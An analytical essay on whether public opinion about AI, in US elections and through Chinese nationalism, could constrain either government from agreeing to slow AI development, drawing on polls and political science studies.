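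Analysts disagree about how much AI affected votes, and the election is a poor test because voters had many other reasons to oppose the president. Zapler reports that 48 per cent said the cost of living would matter most to their vote, and that 56 per cent of Americans opposed the war in Iran. If a voter was angry about both petrol prices and AI, the House results don't show which complaint decided their vote.

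A small number of people who choose a candidate because of AI could still matter in a close race. Suppose they make up 3 per cent of voters in a district and favour the more cautious candidate by two to one. That candidate gains 2 per cent of the vote and the opponent gains 1 per cent, a net advantage of one percentage point. This would rarely change the result unless the race was very close.

Even those votes may have had little to do with China. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll that Zapler cites, only 11 per cent of Americans said they would want a data centre built in their community, and even Republicans rejected the projects by three to one. Opposing a local data centre does not show whether a voter thinks the United States should slow down if China doesn't.

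The result may still affect policy, because politicians act on what they think an election meant. But Trump could veto any AI bill that Congress passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. He also can't run for president again, so public opinion may constrain him less than it constrains members of Congress who face re-election.

### Nationalism and the state in China

The argument that public opinion constrains Chinese leaders rests mainly on nationalism. Many analysts argue that public anger pushes leaders to act tough in territorial disputes and makes it hard for them to back down, and Quek and Johnston found that approval fell when a leader yielded to American threats. AI could provoke similar feelings. In parallel surveys, Quek and two colleagues found that Americans' national pride came largely from ideas, while Chinese pride tended to have material sources.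 A successful AI industry is a material achievement, so a government that agreed to hold it back might seem to be giving up something people were proud of.

The opposing argument is that Beijing shapes the public opinion it cites as a constraint. It controls the schools and much of the news, so it can encourage resentment of the United States and later tell American negotiators that the public won't allow a concession. If it can also calm that resentment when it wants a deal, public opinion constrains it much less than it appears to.

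Chan and Quek's *Managing Nationalism* experiments suggest that the Chinese government can shift public opinion, because its arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival. The abstract on the University of Hong Kong page calls the method a "question-as-treatment" design, so the survey questions themselves apparently presented the arguments.

But highly patriotic people were harder to persuade, and they are presumably the most likely to protest against a concession. A government that has won over the average citizen may therefore still worry about protests from this minority. These patriots were more receptive when they knew the government was trying to persuade them, so an open appeal from the leadership for an AI agreement might work better than a quiet change in news coverage.

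Respondents also heard only the government's side. In a real crisis, they might see online posts accusing their leaders of weakness, at least until censors removed the posts. An experiment that included such posts would be a harder test of whether the state can calm feelings it has helped create.

A shared attitude can also have different effects under different governments. In a 2018 study, Bell and Quek found that the Chinese public was as reluctant to use force against democracies as Western publics are. Political scientists had used that reluctance to help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, but the finding suggests that this peace also depends on how a political system turns public attitudes into policy. Chinese citizens could likewise be as willing as Americans to accept a limit on AI and still have less influence over whether their government agrees to one.
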